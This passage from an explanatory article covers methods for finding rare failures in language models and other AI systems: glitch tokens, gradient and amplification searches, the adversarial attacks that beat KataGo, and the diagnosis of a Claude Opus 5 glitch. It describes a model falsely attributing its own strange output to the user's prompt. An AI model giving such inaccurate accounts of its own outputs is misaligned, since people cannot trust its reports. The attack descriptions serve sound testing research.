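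Newer models show a similar spread. Land and Bartolo tested 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 8B and confirmed 556, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. GlitchQuiz flagged 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17% of the vocabulary. Its rates across ten models ranged from 11.9% to 19.5%.

The two Llama figures come from different models. Tang and colleagues tested a later version with post-training, and they included partial tokens, which Land and Bartolo left out. Land and Bartolo also tested only a small part of the vocabulary, but this probably explains little of the difference, since their test of OLMo's full vocabulary added only 16 tokens. GlitchMiner's figure for Llama 3.1 8B falls between the two, with 1,164 failures among the 2,000 tokens tested.

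GlitchQuiz's repetition task alone flagged 11,733 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, so the extra tasks, spelling and counting, account for nearly half of the difference between 556 and 22,026. The remaining difference, a factor of 21, comes from how the two methods test whether a model can repeat a token. GlitchQuiz asks once and requires an exact copy, while the other method gives the model many examples and passes a token if the model assigns it a probability of at least 1%.

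### Does miscounting show a fault in the token?

Counting characters is the least reliable of the three tasks, because a model can only have learned a token's length indirectly. GPT-4 said "(String" has eight characters instead of seven, but this error could easily come from a general weakness at counting rather than a problem with that token.

Tang and colleagues argue that the failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, since the models count at least 80% to 88% of their vocabularies correctly. This isn't very convincing, because a model that is generally bad at counting might still get most short tokens right and fail on long ones, which would produce a similar pass rate. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing tokens of the same length.

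They also checked whether their conclusions depended on the counting task. They repeated the analysis with tokens that failed repetition, tokens that failed repetition or spelling, and tokens that failed any task. Across the ten models, the totals were 146,079, 207,604 and 265,098, respectively. The four repair methods ranked in the same order each time, which supports that ranking but doesn't establish which definition is right for measuring how common glitch tokens are. All three definitions also rely on the same prompts, so the check can't show how much different wording would change the totals.

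The figures allow a more direct comparison because they cover a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, and the models in each pair share a vocabulary.

| Failures | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | 23,464 | 21,740 |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | 11,688 | 7,820 |
| Counting only | 5,447 | 2,390 | 13,135 | 6,485 |

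In both families, the larger model had less than half as many failures in counting alone, but only 7% to 14% fewer failures in repetition. So counting seems to depend much more on the model's capability than repetition does. The larger models may also have learned more about each token from the same number of examples, so the tokens may still contribute to the counting failures. Still, the difference is a good reason to report the three tasks separately and not to treat a failure in counting alone as evidence of an under-trained token.

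### Testing through an interface

GlitchMiner needs gradients and GlitchProber needs activations, so neither works on a model that a tester can reach only through a chat window or an API. The tester can't apply the 1% criterion either, unless the interface reports the token's probability. Otherwise, the tester has to judge candidate tokens from the text of the model's answers, taking the candidates from the tokeniser or from a related open model.

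For this situation, Land and Bartolo asked the model to reformat Python code containing a list of passwords, which included the suspect tokens, so that each password was on its own line. They told the model never to change the values, because doing so would break the program. They found that this prompt led to fewer false positives than other prompts. They put a label in front of some tokens, partly so that the password would not start with a space. A label can change how the tokeniser splits the string, so it is worth checking the result if the tokeniser is public.

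Given this prompt, Mistral's closed "medium" model could not copy strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fits with a leak suggesting that the model was derived from Llama 2 70B. One Chinese character seemed to make GPT-4o end its answer. Some older OpenAI models couldn't tell their own wrong copies from the originals, so a tester should compare the strings with a program rather than ask the model whether it copied them correctly.

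It also helps to start a new conversation for each attempt and to repeat the test several times, since many interfaces don't let users remove all randomness. If the model consistently fails to copy the string but copies it correctly when it contains an extra space, the token is a likely cause. This evidence is weaker if the tokeniser is secret.

Ready-made lists can save time, but their results are easy to misread. garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, includes a probe that asks a model to repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Many of the strings on its list are anomalous tokens from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary. A newer model with a different tokeniser will probably receive them as several familiar pieces and copy them easily, so a perfect score on this probe is almost no evidence that the model can handle the tokens in its own vocabulary.

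## Searching for failures that no single token explains

A tester can prompt a model with every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but not with every sentence. That vocabulary gives 10 billion ordered pairs of tokens and a million billion ordered triples. At 1,000 tests per second, testing the single tokens would take under two minutes, the pairs 116 days and the triples more than 31,000 years. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

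Random sampling would almost never hit a failure confined to one input in a billion. A search can do much better if it uses the result of each test to choose the next one. The search needs some signal that it is getting closer to a failure, and search methods differ mainly in where they get this signal.

### Coverage-guided testing

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by the share of its lines that the tests have run. A bug in a line that never ran can't show up. Pei, Cao and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017), with neurons in place of lines:

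neuron coverage = neurons active in at least one test / all neurons

A neuron counts as active if its value exceeds a chosen threshold. The tester starts with ordinary inputs and alters them slightly. If an altered input activates a neuron that no earlier test activated, the tester keeps it and alters it further. Suppose the tests so far have activated 700 of 1,000 neurons, and darkening a photograph activates five more. Coverage, the share of neurons activated by at least one test, rises from 70% to 70.5%, so the tester keeps the darkened photograph. The tester also needs a way to recognise wrong answers, such as running several networks trained for the same task and looking for inputs on which they disagree.

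The analogy with lines of code is weak because a failure may depend on a combination of neurons. Two neurons can each be active in some test without ever being active together, and 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. Similarly, a test set could contain every token and still miss all the improbable bigrams.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards some outputs. A coverage-guided search can still find real failures, but if it finds none, high coverage is poor evidence that few exist.

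A search can also aim to cover different kinds of situations instead of different neurons. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), looks for game situations that defeat trained players. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different examples instead of refining a single best one. This seems closer to what a tester wants, though the result depends on who decides which situations count as different.

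### Following the gradient

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the loss. For an image whose pixels have gradients g₁, g₂, …, changing the pixels by δ₁, δ₂, … gives

change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the loss rises most when every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its gradient. The increase is then ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where g₁, g₂, … are the gradients for each pixel. With 10,000 pixels, gradients of size 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the loss rises by 10. If the pixels change in random directions instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the loss typically moves by only about 0.1. This helps explain why an image classifier can tolerate random noise and yet fail on a picture that looks unchanged to a person.

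Text is harder to search because a token can't be changed slightly. The search instead uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, runs the model on the most promising swaps, and repeats. GlitchMiner does this with single tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins found the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" while working on a search over whole prompts.

If the tester runs the final input through the model and it fails, the failure is real. The search doesn't show how often users will send similar inputs, because it looks for the worst case. If it finds nothing, it may have gotten stuck. The search follows the slope from its starting point, and where the model's answer hardly changes, there is little slope to follow, even if a failing input is only a few tokens away.

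### Amplifying what training changed

Some failures depend more on chance than on the input. A model might answer an ordinary prompt well 9,999 times and badly once. The tester could look for a prompt with a higher elicitation probability, but it is also possible to change the model. Developers usually have a version from before the latest round of training, and they can exaggerate the difference between the two versions:

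log p(amplified) = log p(after) + α (log p(after) − log p(before)) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose training raised the probability of some bad continuation a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Setting α = 1 multiplies the probability by roughly another hundred, to about 9%, and α = 2 raises it to about 91%. The tester now needs a handful of samples to find the continuation instead of thousands.

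In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) credit the method to Aranguri and McGrath (2025) and run it in reverse to bring back a failure that training suppressed. In their main example, developers had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in the same amount of time whatever the codes are. The failure is an ordinary "==" comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from either version typically contain no failure. When the researchers moved the original model's probabilities away from the trained version's by 4.5 times the difference between them, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

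Nobody uses the amplified model, however, and with a large enough α it will write things that the real one practically never would. A failure found this way is therefore a lead, and the tester still has to establish how likely the real model is to produce it. (Estimating a rate from amplified samples is a problem of its own.)

An empty result also doesn't rule out every failure. If a bad continuation had a probability of 1 in 1,000 both before and after training, there is no difference to amplify, so its probability stays the same. Reichherzer and colleagues note that when a failure can take several forms, as in longer pieces of code, amplification doesn't always reproduce them all.

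The method needs the full next-token probabilities of two model versions with the same tokeniser, so in practice only the developer can use it unless the model is open. Developers use it. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a four-page section on the technique in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another approach compares the internal features of two models, which can differ in design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to find "unknown unknowns", and as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

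A tester with only one version can bias the sampling instead, if a program can score the outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this to find very hard-to-read stories from a small model trained on children's stories. Their program cuts an existing story short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme readability scores. Repeating this many times produces stories that ordinary sampling almost never would. The method can only find what the score measures, so a story that was easy to read but made no sense would not stand out.

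### Tests written by another program

Prompts that people write tend to resemble each other, so testers increasingly use programs to write them. SURF, a tool described in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting the user without reason. It then searches over combinations of prompt attributes, concentrating on those that most reliably produce the failure. Concentrating the search matters because there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three attributes from 500. SURF works through an ordinary interface and has found unintended behaviour in several leading models.

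SURF selects prompts because they fail, so the share of its prompts that fail can't be read as the model's failure rate. A search can also turn up failures by chance. Suppose a program tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the failure. About ten will fail, though they are no more likely to fail than the rest, and all ten will almost certainly pass on a second attempt. A tester should therefore rerun each failing prompt many times before concluding that something in it triggers the failure.

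If such a search finds nothing, the result applies only to the described failure and the listed attributes. For example, a search for needless contradictions would probably have missed a model that filled its reasoning with the word "are".

A weak search can make one model look much more robust than another when the real difference is modest. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models trained on chess games against several automated adversaries, using the length of the resulting move sequences as one measure of robustness. Models trained to match a whole distribution of next moves lasted longer than models trained on single next moves. They lasted nearly three times as long against some of the weaker adversaries, but the advantage was smaller against stronger ones.

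### How a poor player beats superhuman Go programs

The most thorough searches of this type have been in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It looks ahead before each move, and the number of positions it examines (its "visits") can range from one to millions.

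Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker's network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When planning ahead, the attacker queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to that network's weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the fixed version and learn very little, so training began against an early, weak version. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

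The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. The researchers then added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the search against the patched program and found an attack that was much harder to repair. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the unpatched KataGo, the attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the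 best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo are evidence of a specific weakness in KataGo rather than of better play overall. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but such a weak player should win practically no games against either program.

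KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. The search that found the fault used about 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. Finding the fault this way does not show how often it matters in ordinary play.

### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with these rings, or "cyclic" groups, to start 0.08% of its training games, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which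 combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, the design behind most language models.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original | no search | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
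| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer version | original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining fixed the original attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without any search, and all 50 games with 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues went on training the attacker against the new networks, it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. A tester who had tried only the original attacker would have missed this remaining weakness.

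The defences did make attacks take more resources and succeed less often. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 network lost 65% of games to the new cyclic attacker at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536.

The nine-round experiment shows that a search can miss a strong attack that exists. Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed more robust than the rest because they held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the last attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had simply got stuck. Similarly, the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits, but the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

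The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently for nothing, and then needs to capture one stone in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so the attacker rescues a group that had seemed lost. The search found this attack only after the researchers restarted it from an earlier version of the attacker that had not yet converged on rings.

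The transformer result rules out the explanation that the weakness comes from convolutional networks' focus on small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom encounter these positions. Network design may still have some influence. *ResTNet* (2024), a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the attacker's success from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 games with circular patterns. This is an improvement on known positions, but testing on a fixed set can't show what weaknesses an attacker trained against ResTNet itself would find.

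The same thing has happened outside Go. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a search program looked for errors that would make a network fail at correcting faults in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced successful attacks at its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A second search program, trained from scratch, then found another weak point.

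KataGo has since released stronger networks that use transformers, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the analysis service AI Sensei runs one on its servers. Nobody seems to have published a search for cyclic attacks against these networks, but players still consider the weakness unfixed. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is weak evidence about any current network, because Ke was describing what others had worked out and the article names no program version or game record.

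### Are these inputs realistic?

Some searches for KataGo's failures are open to the fair objection that no sensible person plays like the attacker, so the failures hardly matter. Wang and colleagues describe work that another group did at about the same time, which made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. The recorded moves then implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which it would rarely do. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would not need this method, because they could make KataGo resign.

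Wang and colleagues' own attacker can only place stones or pass, so every position it reaches can arise in a legal game. People can reach these positions too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

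So the objection is mostly about frequency, and frequency depends on who is playing. Suppose a bot plays a million games, and one ordinary game in 100,000 drifts by chance into a cyclic position that the bot loses. The bot loses ten games this way. If one opponent in 1,000 has learned the trick and wins 90% of the time, the bot loses another 900. The accidental losses might have been all that mattered before 2022, but the method is now public, and a failure rate measured on games from before then would badly underestimate the bot's losses to people who have read about it.

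## Working out what caused an anomaly

A failing input rarely shows what caused the failure. The same garbled answer could come from a token the model never learned, from post-training, from the software that runs the model, or from chance. If the tester changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, the result should differ depending on the cause.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
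|---|---|---|
| Chance | Send the identical request many times | Only some answers fail |
| The tokeniser | Tokenise the exact text, then turn the tokens back into text | The tokens are not the expected ones, or the text comes back changed |
| An unlearned token or an unfamiliar pair of tokens | Give the model the same text in smaller tokens | The failure disappears |
| This model's training data | Try another model with the same tokeniser | The other model copes |
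| Post-training | Compare the base model, from before post-training, with the finished one | Only the finished model fails |
| The serving system | Run the same model with the same settings on another service | Only one service fails |
| The surrounding format | Change the punctuation, the position of the text or the developer's instructions | The failure comes and goes with the format |

The tokeniser test is the round-trip check that Land and Bartolo run on whole vocabularies, applied to a single string.

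### Giving the model the same text in different tokens

A tokeniser cuts a given text in only one way, its canonical tokenisation, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, " cat" could also be " c" + "at", or a space followed by "cat". If every possible piece is in the vocabulary, a string of n characters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenisations, so the four characters of " cat" would have eight. With an open model, a tester can change the tokens while keeping the text the same, by bypassing the tokeniser and supplying the token numbers directly.

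This test is useful only if models can handle some unusual tokenisations, even though these almost never appear in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models often handle them well. They tested three post-trained models, with unchanged weights, on questions from 20 benchmarks. They split the text either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

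| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models seem to manage this because they learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. Zheng and colleagues cite an explanation based on related words that have no tokens in common. In GPT-2, for example, "dictionary" is a single token, while "dictionaries" is split into "diction" and "aries". Learning to spell gives a model a general way to relate such words.

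If a model fails on a string as one token but handles the same string in smaller tokens, the cause is very probably the token or its combination with neighbouring tokens, because the unusual tokenisation should, if anything, make the task harder, as with the improbable bigrams. If the model fails with both tokenisations, the tester should also try ordinary words of similar length, split in the same way. If the model handles those words, the cause probably lies in the string's content, the task or the format. If it fails on them too, it handles unusual tokenisations too poorly for the test to be informative.

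Tolerance for unusual token splits varies a lot between models and tasks. On an easy science test, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. Performance generally got worse as the tokens got smaller, so it makes sense to split a suspect token into only two or three pieces and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. All three models kept more of their score when they wrote out an answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a model writing an answer benefits from its own recent output, which has normal tokens.

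Base models have much more trouble answering retokenised requests. One was given a recipe request split into single characters and began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated 90.8% of unusually tokenised words correctly, about as many as the post-trained version (92.0%). Zheng and colleagues think both versions recognise the words but treat them as misspelt. The base model then continues in the same style, while post-training has taught the other version to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. A tester who retokenises text for a base model should therefore ask it to repeat a word rather than answer open-ended questions.

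The test can also mislead in the other direction, because some tasks are easier with smaller tokens even when the model has learned every token well. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases with single characters and 66.5% with normal tokens. On sums with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right ("1", "000", "000") instead of from the left ("100", "000", "0") raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. These gains aren't evidence that any token is under-trained, so repetition is a better task for this test than counting or arithmetic.

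### Comparing models, versions and services

Testing a second model that uses the same tokeniser can show whether the problem lies in one model's training or in the string itself, as it did for " SolidGoldMagikarp". If both models fail, the result is harder to interpret because they may have learned from similar web pages. The second model also needs to pass the same test on ordinary strings.

A fault that already exists in the base model can't come from post-training. But base models aren't trained to answer requests, so to compare the base and post-trained versions, the tester needs a prompt that works for both, such as a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for closed models, because companies seldom release the base version.

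Testing a model on a second serving system is useful because its answers depend on more than its weights, as OpenAI's graphics-chip fault of 2024 showed. For a fair comparison, both services need the same model version, temperature and system prompt (instructions that developers place before the user's message). A chat website usually adds its own long system prompt, so a fault that appears only on the website or only through the programming interface may not come from the machines.

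### Claude Opus 5 and the missing document

On 27 July 2026, users of X reported that Anthropic's newly released model Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to messages containing a line of dashes. The model sometimes wrote an entire short story or technical document, and sometimes what looked like a message from a user. Two days later, the phrase "see the below" followed by a dangling dash spread as another version of the trigger.

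Most of the measurements come from one blogger, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026). His study used 649 calls to Claude Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's own interface. The model itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the findings and rejected two of them. The study took less than a day. Its largest effects are probably real, but the finer distinctions are based on very few calls.

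The blogger first sent short strings with no system prompt and measured the replies. Most of the strings that triggered the fault have a function in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. For example, `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a dividing line.

| Message | Average length of reply, in tokens | Fault? |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | yes |
| `----------` | 1,399 | yes |
| `---` | 1,326 | yes |
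| `___` | 666 | yes |
| `===` | 464 | yes |
| `***` | 254 | yes |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84–223 | no |
| `--` | 96 | no |
| `-` | 91 | no |
| `hi` | 34 | no |

The table is useful for showing which strings trigger the fault, but the order within it means little, because there were only about five calls per message (72 in total) and ten identical calls with `---` produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. Six different strings triggered the fault, so a single under-trained token is an unlikely cause. `<hr>`, the HTML tag for a dividing line, did not trigger it, so the meaning "dividing line" isn't enough to cause the fault.

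The triggers mostly look like the beginning of a document, or introduce text that doesn't follow. This description fits the evidence better than the narrower one in Austin's Nerdy Things, which concludes that the trigger is valid Markdown. `>` and `1.` are also valid Markdown (they start a quotation and a numbered list) but caused no trouble, and "See the below" contains no heading or dividing line.

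Some replies started in the middle of a word or clause. Hidden markers from the chat template, which software puts around each message, might have been leaking into the answers, or the model might have been continuing the user's text. To find out which, the blogger sent `---` followed by the line `layout: post`, which resembles the settings at the top of a blog file. Replies began with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:", which turn the user's last word into "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories", all plausible names for further settings. Text leaking from a fixed template could not depend on the user's last word, so it was not the source of these replies.

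Another possible cause is a fault in how the template marks the end of the user's message, since the model would also continue the message if that marker were missing. A comment in *Edward James Young's Shortform* suggests broken markers as the cause of an earlier case in which Claude seemed to write the user's side of a conversation. However, a missing marker should affect ordinary messages too. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo" 12 times, the model replied each time that the message seemed to be cut off. It did continue a broken word in the title line of a document. So the marker was probably in place, and the model failed to act on it when the message looked like an unfinished file.

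The fault appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's interface, which makes a problem with one company's machines unlikely. (The two services might still format messages with the same software.) The format had a much larger effect. On Anthropic's interface, between 7 and 10 of every 12 replies to `---` were documents when there was no system prompt. With a prompt saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of 24 replies were. Suppose the prompt made no difference, and seven of the 36 replies were going to be documents anyway. The chance that all seven would fall among the 12 without a prompt is

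C(12, 7) / C(36, 7) = 792 / 8,347,680

or about 1 in 10,500, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

With the model's reasoning mode off, a shorter prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", left the rate at 9 of 12. With reasoning on and no system prompt, the model produced 10 documents in 12 replies. With both the short prompt and reasoning, it produced only one in 12. A tester who tried each change separately would have concluded that neither helped, so promising changes are also worth testing together.

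Another fault found during the study also depended on a combination. Anthropic's interface refused all 12 requests consisting of the heading "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". It refused none of 12 when the blogger removed the number, and none of 12 when he replaced the cartographer with a blacksmith. It refused four of 12 requests consisting only of "Maintenance Log 447:". The usage records for refused requests showed 45 to 70 generated tokens, most of which never reached the user. This suggests that a separate filter stopped the replies. If so, studying the language model alone might never explain the refusals.

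### How far the diagnosis gets

The blogger's remedy doesn't seem to work for every version of the trigger. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, got several hundred strange replies, mostly by entering "see the below —", and the fault occurred even on Claude's website, which adds its own system prompt. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* couldn't reproduce the fault in more than 30 attempts on the website but succeeded through the programming interface. Another succeeded about 70% of the time after switching to a different kind of dash. A third compared several accounts and found that some never showed the fault. These reports aren't a controlled comparison, but they show why a tester should record the exact characters, service, account and date.

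Some users thought they were seeing other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely, because the imagined user messages contained expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing", and many included details of Nicholls's own life from the website's saved memory. This evidence can't rule out that some replies contained a leak. But post-training exposes a model to many user messages, so it could write new ones without copying any.

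The best remaining explanation is that Opus 5 sometimes continues the user's text as a base model would. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They trained a small base model to follow instructions, then gave it text split into single characters. About 79% of the words in its answers were common English words. When they removed the chat template from both training and testing, so that instruction and response ran together, the figure fell to 7%. Models therefore learn to answer the user's text rather than imitate it, and this skill depends on the format. Opus 5 may have learned it incompletely for messages that look like unfinished documents. The model didn't simply turn back into a base model, since its replies still contained much that came from post-training, including Claude's style and conversations between a labelled user and assistant.

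Comparing Opus 5 with its base version would test this explanation, but Anthropic hasn't released that version and does not seem to have published an account of the fault. Nicholls found that the predecessor, Opus 4.8, had the same fault, and that by 2 August the fault had become much harder to trigger in Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed something. If so, outsiders can no longer repeat the original tests under the original conditions.

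### An emoji that does not exist

A strange answer can also come from the model's output side, even when the input is ordinary. Unicode, the standard that defines computer characters, has never included a seahorse emoji, but when users ask for one, GPT-5, Claude and other models often answer that it exists, then print other emoji and try to correct themselves.

*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the programmer Theia Vogel on two possible reasons why LLMs falsely believe that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people believe it too, and their comments are in the training data. There are also emoji for many other sea animals, so a seahorse is a reasonable guess. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018.

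The false belief doesn't explain why the model prints the wrong symbol. According to an explanation by Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model has to produce a hidden state that resembles an emoji's output embedding in order to print that emoji. For a seahorse, it seems to combine "seahorse" and "emoji", as it would for any other animal, but no token matches the combination, so the model prints the nearest existing one.

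Suppose embeddings had just three entries, for "horse", "sea" and "emoji", and the hidden state was (1, 2, 2). Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives these logits:

| Token | Output embedding | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| seahorse emoji (not in the vocabulary) | (1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| the word "horse" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The fish emoji gets the highest logit among the tokens that exist. (Real emoji often consist of several tokens, which makes the actual process more complicated.) After the model outputs the fish, it receives the fish as input and can detect that it isn't a seahorse, but a second attempt has the same problem because there is still no seahorse emoji to output.

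The model parses the question correctly but has no correct symbol to print, so splitting the question into smaller tokens wouldn't fix the error. A useful control is to ask for the fish and horse emoji. If the model prints those correctly, it doesn't have a general problem with emoji. Someone with the weights can also use the logit lens, as Vogel did in this case. This method applies the output embeddings to hidden states from earlier layers to show which tokens score highest.

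### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation of an anomaly can be wrong because of the same fault that caused the anomaly. When users asked Opus 5 why it had written its strange replies, it consistently attributed the text to their own prompt. This was false, and it is the mistake we would expect if the model had trouble telling the user's text from its own.

A model asked to explain an earlier answer generates new text from the conversation so far. It has no log of the calculations behind that answer, and it may also be wrong about its input. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the other word was spelt correctly but tokenised unusually. The post-trained model was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If asked why it had trouble with a text, this model might well cite spelling mistakes that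 weren't there.

Explanations can also change from one sample to the next. Nicholls repeatedly gave Opus 5 the same prompt, ending in "The truth is". In one reply the model said it was conscious, and in another that it had "no interior". A tester who saw only one reply could have accepted either account, so it helps to ask several times in new conversations.

Some evidence suggests that models can report on their internal states in limited ways. Anthropic researchers inserted a concept into Claude's internal activations, and Claude sometimes detected it. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce this in a large open model from Meta, and suggests that the ability may come from Anthropic's post-training. Detecting an inserted concept is also much easier than explaining why a reply went wrong.

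A model's explanation can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Opus 5 often completed the title "The Cartographer of" with something absent, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten". It correctly predicted that this would happen more with people who record things than with people who make them. The rate was 10 of 12 for cartographers and 15 of 24 for archivists, but 4 of 24 for blacksmiths and none of 24 for cobblers. It also suggested that the pattern came from literary fiction. If so, presenting the title as a short story should have produced more absences for the blacksmith, but the rate was 2 of 12 with every presentation the blogger tried.

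## What a test without failures shows

Many tests produce no failures. Such a result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs like those in the test, though it doesn't prove that the system never fails. The limit takes one line to calculate, but it is much less informative about rare kinds of input than it looks, and several of its assumptions often fail in practice.

### The rule of three

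Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester draws n of them at random. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system passes them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean tests, a failure rate as high as 0.3% is still plausible. Bringing that upper limit down to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Both figures come from the rule that the limit is 3/n, where n is the number of clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the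 exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better, and it gives a limit of 39% after six clean tests.

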